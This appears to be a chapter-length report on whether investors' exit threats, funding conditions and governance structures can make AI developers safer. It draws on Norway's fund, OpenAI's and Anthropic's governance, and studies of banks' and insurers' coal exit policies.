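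Exit can also do harm. A boycott sometimes persuades firms to spend more on preventing a problem than the problem would have cost. For AI, this could happen if investors insisted on an expensive test that detected very few dangerous models.

### Threatening to leave and offering to return

A threat to sell can work even if no sale follows, but only if managers expect a sale to hurt. According to *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior* (2023), the threat must be able to change the share price significantly, and socially responsible funds may lack the staff and expertise to press companies in other ways.

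A company also needs something to gain by improving. In *Socially Responsible Divestment*, Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier point out that a fund that excludes a whole industry gives its companies no reason to change, since the fund will sell them all regardless. They compare this to paying a manager a flat salary. They propose "tilting", in which the fund mostly avoids a harmful industry but holds the companies that take corrective action. For example, a fund might avoid most AI developers but buy shares in one that lets an outside laboratory test every model before release.

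The disadvantage of tilting, or buying the better company's shares, is that it helps that company raise money and grow. A developer that tests its models carefully could use cheaper capital to build more powerful ones. Edmans and colleagues find that tilting is better than exclusion when corrective action costs little and removes much of the harm, and when managers care a lot about the share price. Exclusion may be better for controversial weapons, because a manufacturer can do little to make them less harmful.

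The original model assumes that the investor announces a strategy and keeps to it. Edmans and colleagues (2022) drop this assumption in a revised version, where very strong social concerns can backfire. An investor that finds the industry repellent will refuse to buy even after a company improves. The company's managers can foresee this, so they don't reform. They reform only if the investor cares enough to reward improvement but not so much that it would refuse to buy even if they did.

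Disclosure also has different effects in the two versions. In the first, better information lets the investor reward a real improvement at lower cost. In the second, more disclosure can discourage reform, because the share price then reflects more of the cost of reform to the company. An investor can at least partly avoid the commitment problem by publishing an exit rule that includes a promise to return.

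### Building an exit rule

A good exit rule specifies the trigger, the warning, the conditions for reinvesting, what evidence counts and how long the company has to repair a breach. Norway's sovereign wealth fund used one of the best-known procedures of this kind until late 2025. The fund invests the country's oil and gas revenue abroad and owns shares in more than 8,500 companies.

Norway's parliament set the ethical guidelines for the country's wealth fund in 2004. They exclude companies for some products, such as nuclear weapons, and for some conduct, such as serious violations of people's rights in war. An independent five-member Council on Ethics investigated companies, often for months or years, and recommended which to exclude. The central bank's board made the final decision and usually agreed with the council, according to MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical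 rules after US scrutiny*, a Reuters report. After the fund sold its shares, the council published its reasons, which other investors could use for their own decisions.

The bank could also place a company under observation instead of selling, or try to change its conduct as a shareholder. Exclusions could be lifted. The fund excluded Walmart in 2006 over its treatment of workers and lifted the exclusion in 2019.

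The table compares Norway's procedure with a rule that a pension fund could adopt for AI developers:

| | Norway's procedure before the suspension | A possible rule for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A banned product, or an unacceptable risk of contributing to serious violations | Releasing a frontier model without outside safety tests |
| Evidence | An investigation by the council | A report by an independent laboratory |
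| Warning | The council sends the company a draft and invites a reply | The fund writes to the developer's board |
| Deadline | No single repair period for all companies | 90 days to withdraw the model or complete the tests |
| Return | The bank lifts the exclusion when the reasons for it no longer apply | The fund may buy again after two properly tested releases |

Norway's test of "unacceptable risk" can cover conduct that nobody foresaw when writing the rule, which would be useful for a technology that changes quickly. The AI rule is more predictable, because the developer knows what to do and by when. But it would miss a developer that ran every required test and then gave criminals access to the model. A fund could combine the two rules, with fixed triggers for the most obvious breaches and an independent council for everything else.

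### Norway suspends its procedure

On 4 November 2025, Norway's parliament voted to suspend ethical exclusions from the country's sovereign wealth fund while the government reviewed the rules. Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg said that 16% of the fund's shareholdings were in seven companies, Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Broadcom, according to HotNews.ro's *Mutare șoc a Norvegiei, care suspendă regulile de investiții etice ale fondului*. He argued that the guidelines might have forced the fund to sell its shares in the world's largest companies, and that it would then no longer be a broad index fund.

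According to Dagens PS's *Förslaget*, Stoltenberg told the *Financial Times* that the suspension was meant to avoid forced sales of shares in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. The concern was the companies' work for Israel, not the safety of their AI.

The United States had also pressured Norway. In August 2025, the fund sold its shares in the American manufacturer Caterpillar over Israel's use of its bulldozers in the Palestinian territories. Prominent Republicans then called for visa restrictions on the fund's managers and punitive tariffs on Norway, according to Investor.bg's *Норвегия замразява етичните съображения за инвестиции на инвестиционния си фонд*. The Norwegian government denied that fear of upsetting the United States had led to the suspension.

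MyJoyOnline reported in October 2026 that the fund had made no ethical divestments since the vote. The council now sends its recommendations to the fund's manager, Norges Bank Investment Management, instead of the central bank's board.

A government-appointed commission proposed permanent changes on 15 October 2026. The fund could still exclude companies on ethical grounds, but the council would supply analyses without recommending what to do, and would no longer publish them automatically, according to extraETF's *Tabu-Bruch beim Norwegischen Staatsfonds*. Under the proposals, the fund could also buy shares in companies that make nuclear weapons for Norway's allies. The public consultation runs until 15 January 2027, and the government plans to present its position in the spring. If it adopts the proposals, it can expect a majority in parliament to support them.

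Brandtzæg, who heads the Norwegian oil fund's ethics council, has said he will resign if the proposed changes pass (ABC Color, *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza*, 2026). He argues that the old procedure kept politics out of decisions about individual companies.

Norway's suspension of its fund's rule weakens the case for threatening AI developers with exit. The fund had a detailed rule, an independent council and two decades of practice, but parliament set the rule aside once it might have applied to companies too large to sell comfortably. Managers at Alphabet or Meta could reasonably expect other funds to do the same. OpenAI might take such a threat more seriously, because an investor can refuse to join a private funding round without having to remove a giant company from its portfolio.

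### Limits on pension funds

Pension trustees have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to manage the fund for its members rather than for the trustees' own causes. US federal law on private-sector pensions requires them to act solely in members' interest, and the Supreme Court held in *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014) that the benefits they must seek are financial. In Britain, the Law Commission advised in 2014 that trustees may act on an ethical concern if they have good reason to think members share it and acting on it does not risk significant financial harm to the fund.

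Trustees can more easily defend selling a developer's shares on the grounds that an accident might lead to ruinous lawsuits than on the grounds that it might hurt strangers. To rely on the financial reason, they need evidence that the share price doesn't already reflect the risk of those lawsuits.

Many pension funds also track an index, meaning they hold every company in a list such as the S&P 500 in proportion to its market value. Suppose AI developers and their suppliers make up 16% of an index, and a $10 billion fund that tracks it sells all its shares in them. If those companies gain 30% in a year and the rest gain 5%, the index returns 9% and the fund only 5%, so its members are $400 million worse off. If the excluded companies instead fall by 30% and the rest still gain 5%, the fund ends the year $560 million ahead of the index. Trustees who are judged against the index may be unwilling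 to risk the first result, even if they think the second is just as likely.

Some funds can't sell their stake in one company and keep the rest of their holdings. A pension fund that invests in a pooled index fund has to accept everything the pool holds, or move its money to a different pool or a separate account. A pension fund that has promised money to a venture capital fund is bound by its contract, though before signing it can sometimes negotiate a right to be excused from particular investments.

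### Calls to leave AI developers

The best-documented calls to sell shares in AI developers and their backers concern war, not the safety of AI models. During Norway's 2025 election campaign, the Socialist Left Party said it would support a Labour government only if the country's sovereign wealth fund divested from all companies involved in what it called Israel's "illegal war in Gaza", HotNews.ro reported. In July 2025, UN special rapporteur Francesca Albanese published a report criticising Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and the software company Palantir over their business with Israel, according to Investor.bg.

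Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, and Amazon and Microsoft are major investors in AI developers, so a fund that followed these calls would reduce its exposure to frontier AI. But the companies could satisfy the campaigners by ending their work for Israel, without changing how anyone tests or releases an AI model.

Some people who fear catastrophic accidents object to any investment in frontier developers because the money helps the developers build more powerful models sooner. The objection applies most directly to new money, such as an investment in a private funding round at OpenAI. No large institution appears to have publicly sold its shares in a frontier developer because of this objection.

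These critics would also have to decide whether anything could persuade them to invest. If they think nobody should build such models, better tests won't change their minds, and they can consistently exclude developers for good. If they mainly object to untested releases, they would do better to publish the tests they want and promise to invest once a developer has passed them.

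## The case for shielding safety decisions from investors

Safety conditions and exit rules both rely on investors using their power to make a developer safer. Some critics argue that investors mostly want speed and high returns, so giving them more votes, board seats or contract rights would make developers less careful. These critics want investors to have no power over decisions such as whether to release a model. The author and investor Eric Ries argued in June 2026 that shareholder-driven funding erodes a company's founding principles, according to Snappr's *Eric Ries Warns of a Looming AI Governance Crisis*. He wants AI companies to adopt other forms of oversight before investor pressure makes that too hard.

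Shareholders have a financial reason to favour speed, because they can't lose more than the value of their shares, however much harm the company causes. Suppose a developer can release a model now or test it for six months first. If it waits, its shares will be worth $15 billion. If it releases the model now, there is a 90% chance that the shares will be worth $20 billion, and a 10% chance of an accident that makes them worthless and costs other people $100 billion. Immediate release raises the shares' expected value by $3 billion, to $18 billion, so a shareholder who cares only about returns prefers it, even though it imposes an expected loss of $10 billion on other people.

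Venture capital funds may like risk even more. They invest in many companies in the hope that one or two succeed spectacularly, which gives them a reason to encourage risky strategies, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out.

### The pressure to bring back Sam Altman

In 2023, a non-profit board controlled OpenAI, and investors could not elect or remove its directors. On 17 November, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. According to Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the board apparently acted partly out of concern that he was selling products too hastily.

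Microsoft held 49% of the equity in OpenAI's for-profit company, but learned of the board's decision to remove Sam Altman only moments before the public did. It said publicly that it would work with the new leadership, while privately pressing the board to reinstate Altman. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital and other investors also campaigned for his return. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die. One director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission.

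When the board appointed another interim chief executive instead, Microsoft announced that Altman would lead its new AI research team. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to follow him unless the board resigned and he returned. On 22 November, the board gave in and reinstated Altman. All but one of the remaining directors agreed to leave, and Microsoft gained the right to send a board observer.

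Investors clearly helped to reverse the OpenAI board's decision to dismiss Altman, which the board had the legal power to make. It is less clear that they were opposing a safety measure. The board's announcement mentioned Altman's candour and no particular danger, so investors may simply have seen directors wrecking a valuable company without a good explanation. They succeeded without any formal right to intervene because Microsoft could offer jobs to OpenAI's staff and OpenAI depended on Microsoft's computers. Denying investors votes would not have removed either source of pressure.

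### Funding conditional on a restructuring

Two years later, investors attached an explicit condition to their funding. OpenAI's early investors had agreed to cap their profits at up to 100 times what they put in. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to remove the cap and leave the non-profit with a large shareholding but no control. SoftBank had made new funding conditional on replacing the capped company, and this seems to have been part of the motive for the plan, according to Fried and Reiter.

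SoftBank agreed in March 2025 to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, including money from partners, but said the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. In September 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that roughly $19 billion of OpenAI's funding depended on the restructuring.

OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025 and removed the cap, but the non-profit kept control because the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise it, insisted.

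The restructuring is a rare public example of a financing condition changing how a frontier developer is organised. SoftBank used the method that supporters of safety covenants recommend, but to seek uncapped returns. Its condition shows that investors are willing to withhold billions of dollars over something that matters to them, though none is publicly known to have done so over a safety test. SoftBank did not necessarily want less safety, since most investors would dislike a cap on their returns.

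A developer that many investors want to fund can also set conditions for them. In October 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI had asked investors in its $6.6 billion funding round not to fund five rivals, including Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. An investor who agreed could not have moved money to a more careful competitor. The request seems to have had little lasting effect, since Microsoft and Nvidia took part in the round and later bought Anthropic shares.

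### Staff and suppliers who own shares

Keeping ordinary investors away from safety decisions may not be enough, because employees and suppliers often own shares too. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls those who do "superstakeholders". Its title refers to a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about how listed companies lose their social commitments. A bidder offers a high price for a company's shares, planning to drop its costly commitments. Each small shareholder knows that one sale won't decide the outcome, so even those who value the commitments sell. Managers who fear such a bid drop the commitments before anyone makes one.

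OpenAI's employees had a lot of money at stake in 2023, although the company had no public shareholders. A sale of staff shares completed in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. After Altman's dismissal, outside buyers began pulling out of deals for employees' shares, and investors considered valuing their stakes at zero. Unlike ordinary shareholders, the employees and Microsoft could each stop the company from operating, the employees by leaving and Microsoft by switching off its servers.

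The chapter presents this account of the crisis as partly speculative. Many employees may have signed the letter out of loyalty to Altman or fear for their jobs. But if their shares did influence them, much of the pressure would remain even if investors lost their votes. The same problem could arise at Anthropic. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, according to The Tech Portal, and the value of the rest moves with the share price.

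A developer could instead award its staff shares only if it meets safety goals. But this would require a reliable measure of safety, and the board has its own reasons to report good results. Such schemes also usually pay out after about three years, while the harm from a researcher's work might appear much later.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic limit investors' power

The two companies have given control to bodies that investors do not elect, but these bodies have different powers:

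| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the board | The foundation appoints every director | The trust elects four of seven directors; the founders have 50.1% of the votes for the others |
| How directors must treat safety | They may consider only the company's mission | They balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and other people |
| Who can stop a release from outside the company's board | The foundation's safety committee | Nobody has a published power to do so |
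| What other shareholders can do | Remove up to a third of the directors in a year with two-thirds of their votes, but the foundation chooses the replacements | Cast up to 49.9% of the votes on general matters |

OpenAI's safety committee has the stronger formal power, because it can halt a release even when the model is within the company's own risk limits. The attorneys general required this power and a committee chair who does not sit on the company's board. But most of the foundation's other directors sit on both boards, so the people who approve a release largely overlap with those who are supposed to check it.

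The foundation also benefits from OpenAI's profits. If it owned 20% of a company worth $1.25 trillion, a delay that reduced the company's value by 10% would cost the foundation $25 billion that it could otherwise spend on causes its directors support.

Anthropic's trustees have no such stake. They serve one-year terms and choose their successors. The trust's only share carries no right to dividends but lets the trustees elect and remove four directors. The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, though they could replace those four directors with people willing to do it.

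Each founder still at the company has one vote on how to use the founders' share, as Financial Express explains, so any four of the seven can decide. The founders' voting power does not depend on how many ordinary shares they own, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

This protects the founders from other investors, but they are large investors themselves. Each owned about 243 million ordinary shares or options in September 2026, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. They have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Each would still keep about $4 billion in equity, which would rise or fall with the share price.

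Anthropic expects the founders' control to end eventually. Once most of them have left, their special share will disappear and the board will split into three groups with three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Shareholders could then replace only some of the directors they elect each year, which would slow an investor trying to take over the board.

### When mission guardians backfire

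Fried and Reiter call people who can overrule investors for the sake of a mission "guardians". Critics usually worry that guardians will do too little, because they depend on investors' money and nobody rewards them for pursuing the mission. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can also do too much. Investors can't dismiss them for a bad decision, which may damage both the investors and the mission.

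Their first example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to an independent board with power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, the directors announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several US states sold Unilever securities in response, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022, Unilever overruled the directors and gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream permanently. The directors' decision therefore hurt the owner and led to a permanent arrangement for the sales they wanted to stop.

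Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The board nearly destroyed the investors' stakes, and Altman stayed. Sutskever and Mira Murati, whom press reports described as among the more safety-minded leaders, later left to found rival companies. Fried and Reiter conclude that OpenAI may have become less safe.

Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and a dispute about ice cream in Israel has little in common with testing a dangerous model. Fried also served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Supporters of guardians could instead conclude that OpenAI's directors needed more protection, because they failed when staff and Microsoft were able to force them to retreat. The directors might have kept Altman out if they had explained their decision well and secured another supply of computing power first.

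Fried and Reiter prefer guardians whom investors can remove in an extreme case. Before Anthropic listed its shares, a supermajority of its shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and so presumably dismiss them. Anthropic did not publish the required percentage. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised on the arrangement, called this route a failsafe in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) and said the percentage would rise over time.

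In Gioino's *Harvard Law* (2026), a Fortune article about the research, Fried says he expects the trustees to back off if investors really dislike their plans. That would protect investors from a reckless decision, but it could also lead trustees to approve a release they think is unsafe. Fried and Reiter doubt that shareholders would remove the trustees when humanity was truly in danger. But the hardest cases are likely to be those where trustees see a serious danger and shareholders do not.

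It is unclear whether outside shareholders kept this route after the November 2026 listing. The Standard reports that the filing contains provisions for the trust's special share going away. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who read the October version, writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help. Employees have their own class of votes on limited matters.

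If removing the trustees now requires a majority of the general votes, public shareholders could not do it even if they all agreed. The power to override the trust would then have moved from outside investors to founders and staff. Founders and staff may understand the risks better, but many would become richer if the company grew faster.

### When managers ignore investors who want caution

Shielding managers from investors protects careless managers as well as careful ones. In August 2026, Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. The Straits Times reported that the company had spent years resisting shareholders who tried to raise the issue at annual meetings. Nobody can know whether the shareholders' proposals would have prevented the harm, but in this case investors wanted more caution and managers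 had the power to ignore them.

Investors who own shares in many companies may have a financial reason to want caution. In the earlier example, an immediate release raised the developer's expected value by $3 billion but had a 10% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. Suppose half of that harm would fall on other listed companies, and a pension fund owns 1% of the developer and 1% of each of those companies. The fund expects to gain $30 million from its developer shares and lose $50 million on the rest, so it should prefer to wait. A venture fund that owns shares only in the developer should prefer the immediate release.

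The kind of right investors hold matters as well as the kind of investor. Investors who can replace the board can speed up a release or stop one. A covenant that requires tests by an independent laboratory before release can only slow the developer down. But investors can usually waive a covenant, so the developer might avoid the tests by offering them something in return, such as cheaper shares. The parties could reduce this risk by requiring the laboratory's consent to any waiver. Such a covenant would let investors demand caution without giving them general control over safety decisions.

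### Rules that bind every developer

Some people who distrust investors also doubt that companies can shield safety decisions from them. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Altman, argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that AI companies could not reliably govern themselves under pressure for profit, and that governments needed to regulate them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that if a careful developer restricts staff pay or investor returns, its staff and investors can move to a less careful one, so people who think AI is seriously dangerous should not rely on private arrangements.

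Competition also limits what a well-protected board can achieve. Fried and Reiter argue that if only one or two developers have guardians, their rivals will rush to take any profitable opportunity the guardians give up. They cite a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic used to pause work on models it considered potentially dangerous, but said in February 2026 that it would stop doing so if a competitor released a comparable or better one. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's October filing to mean that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it, but will not slow frontier model development unless the whole industry does.

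A law could impose the same tests on Anthropic, Meta and xAI, whoever owned their shares. It could fine a developer that refused them or stop it from selling the model, and investors could not waive the requirement. OpenAI's foundation still controls the company largely because OpenAI began as a charity, which gave public officials legal power over it. They have no such power over Meta or xAI, which did not begin as charities.

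A national law may not reach a developer abroad, and legislators can take years to respond to a new danger. Enforcement also needs money and political support, and Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general have enough of either to supervise OpenAI effectively.

Investors would still have a role if safety depended mainly on law. They could check whether a developer follows the rules before funding it, and press companies they own shares in to disclose their lobbying on AI bills. A pension fund could ask Alphabet, for example, whether it had opposed mandatory testing. Investors could also refuse to make funding conditional on changes that would weaken a foundation or trust, as OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have.

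Investors could even give a developer a financial reason to keep its safety decisions shielded from them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* discusses cheap debt that turns into shares if the company abandons its social mission. Suppose investors lend a developer $1 billion at 2% interest when other lenders would charge 6%. The developer saves $40 million a year for as long as an independent body keeps its power to stop releases. If the developer removes that power, the debt becomes new shares and existing shareholders own a smaller part of the company. The terms would have to make this dilution large enough to deter them. Few investors may want to lend so cheaply, and $40 million a year is a small reward for a company that spends tens of billions on computing.

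## Whether coal companies found other money when banks left

Coal offers some of the best evidence on capital substitution. Since 2014, dozens of banks have promised to stop or limit their financing of coal, and researchers can see who financed each company before and after those promises. Coal companies also rely heavily on bank loans and on bonds that banks sell for them, so they should suffer more than most companies when banks leave.

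The American mining company CONSOL Energy had to find new lenders when it renewed a credit line of $400 million. Green and Vallée (2024), in slides titled *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, list what each bank promised before and after, which adds up as follows:

| Lenders | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nine banks that left | $281.6 million | Nothing |
| Five banks that stayed | $118.4 million | $157 million |
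| Five banks that joined | Nothing | $103 million |
| Total | $400 million | $260 million |

Large banks such as Citibank and Goldman Sachs stopped lending to CONSOL. Regional and local banks replaced half of the lost money, which left the company with 35% less credit. Green and Vallée link some of the departures to binding coal policies, but a bank may also leave because it expects a borrower to do badly. They needed data on many companies to separate the two reasons.

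### Scoring the banks' policies

*Measurement and effects of bank exit policies* (Green and Vallee, 2025), published in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, examines how banks' coal policies affected companies around the world. The January 2024 working paper identifies 82 banks that published coal policies between 2014 and 2021. Those banks had previously provided about 60% of the coal industry's debt financing.

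Few of the policies ban all coal finance. The Japanese bank MUFG stopped financing new coal power plants in 2020, with some exceptions, and also refuses to finance mines that remove mountaintops. Barclays went much further, refusing project loans for new or expanded coal mines and power plants from 2019. It also set dates for ending general finance to companies that get more than a certain share of their revenue from coal: 50% from 2020, 30% from 2025 and 10% from 2030.

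To compare such different rules, Green and Vallee drew up 14 hypothetical deals, such as a loan to an existing customer to expand a mine. A bank's score is the share of these deals that its policy bans. MUFG bans two of the 14 and scores 0.14, while Barclays eventually bans 13 and scores 0.93. The average policy scores 0.55 at its strictest.

Almost all banks with a policy (96%) will at some point refuse to finance a new power plant for a new customer, but only 30% will refuse general finance to an existing mining customer that earns at least a fifth of its revenue from coal. The customer could use that general finance to run its coal mines.

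### Separating the policies from coal's decline

A bank may adopt a strict policy because its coal customers are already borrowing less, in which case it loses little business and the policy changes nothing. To test for this, Green and Vallee compared how much the same company borrowed from different banks in the same year. The company borrowed less from the banks with strict policies. If it had simply needed less money, it should have borrowed less from all of them.

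That comparison shows that banks followed their policies, but not whether other lenders filled the gap. For this, Green and Vallee calculated how exposed each company was to the policies:

Exposure = sum over all banks of (share of the company's financing in 2009–2013 × policy score this year)

Suppose a company raised 60% of its money through a bank that now scores 0.9, and 40% through a bank with no policy. Its exposure is 0.54, while a company with the shares reversed has an exposure of 0.36. If exit policies work, the first company should now borrow less than the second.

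Green and Vallee used bank relationships from before the policies because a company that loses a bank looks for others, and its current list of banks would not show the loss. They also compared companies of similar size within the same country, so a national carbon tax or cheap local gas would affect both sides of the comparison.

The more exposed companies could have been heading for trouble for some other reason, although their borrowing had not been growing more slowly before the policies began. Also, the Dutch bank ING accounts for 37% of the weight in the estimate, so anything unusual about its former customers could distort the result.

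### What happened to borrowing

According to the working paper, a company whose exposure was one standard deviation higher raised about 20% less debt a year. The later slides give a figure of about 15%. Both figures are rough because Green and Vallee took the logarithm of one plus the amount borrowed, to include years with no borrowing, and this makes the percentage depend partly on whether debt is counted in dollars or millions of dollars.

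The same increase in exposure lowered a company's chance of raising any debt in a given year by 3.2 percentage points, from about 57% to 54%. Companies that still borrowed did not borrow measurably less.

Green and Vallee found no clear sign that banks without coal policies replaced the lost lending, or that companies issued more shares instead. The slides report a small rise in borrowing from non-bank lenders, but the evidence for it is weak. To check whether their data left out private loans, Green and Vallee read the disclosures of 38 listed US coal companies. They found $11.9 billion of debt missing from the data, compared with $836 billion recorded. Unlisted companies and those in other countries may have found more private money.

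Borrowing fell more for small companies, mining companies and those that earned most of their revenue from coal. In 2020, Kevin Ball, the finance chief of Whitehaven Coal, a large Australian producer, described its banking relationships as strong. But by 2023, he was saying that coal producers found it increasingly difficult to attract outside funding.

### Plant closures and emissions

Green and Vallee then followed 4,100 coal-fired power units. After 2015, a unit whose owner was one standard deviation more exposed was 41% more likely to close in a given year. If two in 100 units would normally close, about 2.8 would close at that higher rate. Before 2015, when banks had few policies, exposure made no difference to closures. In the working paper, they estimate that the policies raised the yearly chance of closure by about 20% across all the world's coal plants, including those with no exposure.

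The published version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* estimates that the policies prevented 0.62 gigatons (620 million tons) of greenhouse gas emissions from energy production. The working paper estimated about one gigaton without subtracting emissions from the power stations that replaced the closed plants, and suggested halving the figure to account for them. Coal plants worldwide emit roughly 10 gigatons a year, so the published estimate equals about three weeks of their emissions.

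It is less clear that a shortage of money closed the plants. The policies did not measurably reduce power companies' new borrowing, although their long-term debt fell. Green and Vallee suggest that power companies could still raise money for other kinds of energy, which many policies allow. Some owners may therefore have closed coal plants because banks would finance a wind farm but not a new boiler. If so, the policies worked partly because they let banks keep financing other projects.

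The study also compares coal companies with one another, so it can't fully show what happened to the coal industry as a whole. If exposed companies shrank while their competitors grew, the study would find a large effect even if the world burned as much coal as before. World coal production was still growing when Green and Vallee wrote.

*Banking on Coal, Still* (Sondershaus, 2024) gives another reason for caution. After Germany decided in 2020 to phase out coal power, German banks reduced their fossil fuel financing relative to other banks, but did not reduce their funding of coal. Banks worldwide also helped coal companies issue more securities relative to other fossil fuel companies. Sondershaus studied a government's decision rather than banks' own policies, so these results don't contradict Green and Vallee, but they suggest that plenty of money remained for coal companies that could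 get it.

### When insurers left

A company can also lose a service it legally needs, such as the insurance US coal mines must have to operate. *Insurers' Underwriting Policies* (Carradori, von Meyerinck and Sautner, 2025) used freedom-of-information requests to identify the mines' insurers. An insurer that had covered a mine at some time had a 41% chance of still covering it in a given quarter. Adopting a policy that restricted coal insurance lowered that chance by 12.7 percentage points compared with the mine's other insurers.

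Other insurers replaced about 64% of the insurance relationships that the mines lost, according to the July 2026 version of the study. Even so, operators became 2.8 percentage points more likely to abandon mines whose insurers had adopted coal policies. The overall abandonment rate was 11%.

Carradori and colleagues estimate that losing an insurer because of the insurer's coal policy raised a mine's chance of closing by about 6 percentage points on average, and by about 12 points when nobody replaced the insurer. The closures were not concentrated at mines with poor safety records, so insurers do not seem to have left simply because those mines had become more dangerous.

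A mine with enough cash can manage without a loan, but it can't legally operate without insurance. Replacing most of the lost cover therefore wasn't enough to save every mine.

### Why mountaintop-removal policies failed

Some banks had earlier promised to restrict loans for mountaintop removal, which means blasting away the top of a mountain to reach coal. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2023), in *Can Banks Save Mountains?*, found that the promises made no meaningful difference to average lending or to the amount of this mining. The banks adopted their policies at different times, so the researchers could compare lending before and after each change.

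Haushalter and colleagues studied loans from the 80 largest lenders to the coal industry between 2000 and 2020. They found no significant reduction in how often or how much banks lent to these mining companies, and no significant change in the loan terms. Some banks did cut their lending, especially large banks, those under media pressure, and those with depositors in the states where the mining took place. The researchers conclude that many banks announced policies mainly to look greener.

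Campaigners had suspected this much earlier. The environmental group NRDC counted six banks that had drawn up guidelines on mountaintop removal (MTR) coal mining within two years, but argued in *New Banking Policies Still Support MTR Mining* that the guidelines still supported the practice.

The policies in this study were much narrower than most of those that Green and Vallée examined. Under a policy reproduced in Green and Vallée's slides, for example, Wells Fargo refused credit to coal producers "engaged primarily" in mountaintop removal, so a company that did some of it alongside other mining could still borrow. Green and Vallée coded this policy as a ban on mountaintop-removal projects only, and such a ban would not block any of their 14 hypothetical deals.

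The promise also cost banks little, because the business they were giving up was already disappearing. According to Wells Fargo's policy, output from mines with mountaintop-removal permits fell by more than 70% between 2008 and 2016, while total US coal production fell by about 38%.

The number of remaining lenders probably mattered too. Companies can easily replace a bank if few others have the same rule. Green and Vallee cite a 2023 study by Sachdeva and colleagues on Operation Choke Point, a US Justice Department campaign that pressed banks to drop customers in certain industries. The study found that companies that lost their banks fully replaced the loans elsewhere. The campaign pressed only a small group of banks, whereas most of the large lenders to coal eventually adopted policies restricting coal loans.

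The type of asset may also explain part of the difference. A new power plant needs a very large loan that takes decades to repay, and a bank can easily see what the money is for. A company with an existing mine can pay for another year of digging from coal sales or a general loan, and its bank can't easily tell whether that loan funds mountaintop removal or another of the company's mines. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Green and Vallee found that broader policies reduced borrowing most at mining companies.

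No study has tested these explanations against each other. The two studies also cover different countries, periods and measures of lending, so it isn't possible to say how much each difference contributed.

### Most coal policies were partial

Even in the later period, many banks' coal exit strategies allowed them to keep financing coal. Jamet, Bousquet and Masse (2023), in *Determinants of coal exit strategy in the banking industry*, scored the strategies of 111 banks in 31 countries and found that most were partial and that the banks still provided a lot of money to coal companies.

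A bank's strategy depended mainly on its home country's reliance on coal, progress towards cleaner energy, and environmental record. The bank's size also mattered, but its profits, risk and involvement in coal made no difference. Jamet and colleagues conclude that banks largely follow their governments' energy policies.

This makes it harder to attribute closures to the banks alone in countries that were already turning against coal. Green and Vallee's comparison of companies within one country addresses part of this problem. But if banks adopt strict policies mainly where government policy already supports doing so, financiers in a country without such a policy may not act on their own.

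### When dearer money makes a company dirtier

Cutting off money can also make a company's conduct worse. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, found that heavy polluters pollute more when their capital becomes more expensive, while cheaper capital barely changes companies that are already clean. According to their summary for investors, they used data on more than 3,000 large companies from 2002 to 2020 and divided the companies into five groups by emissions per dollar of revenue. The average company in the dirtiest group had 261 times the emissions of the average company in the cleanest.

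A cleaner production method usually costs money now and pays off slowly. Suppose a cement company could spend $100 million on a cleaner kiln that would save it $10 million a year indefinitely. If its capital costs 8% a year, those savings are worth $125 million today, so it should buy the kiln. At 12%, they are worth only $83 million, so it should keep its old one. A company close to bankruptcy has even more reason to choose whatever brings in cash quickly.

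One example in the 2023 version of Hartzmark and Shue's paper is Martin Marietta, an American supplier of building materials. After costly investments, it reduced its emissions from 0.84 to 0.77 tons per ton of cement between 2016 and 2019. If it undid those improvements, it would emit about a million more tons a year, or 30 times the annual emissions of the insurance company Travelers.

Few of the changes in the cost of capital that Hartzmark and Shue studied came from investors' environmental policies. To find changes that a company had not caused itself, they looked, for example, at what happened after share prices fell across the rest of its industry. They assume that companies would react the same way if ethical investors made their capital more expensive. This assumption is plausible for a general boycott, but less so for a bank that refuses to fund a coal boiler and offers to fund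 a cleaner one.

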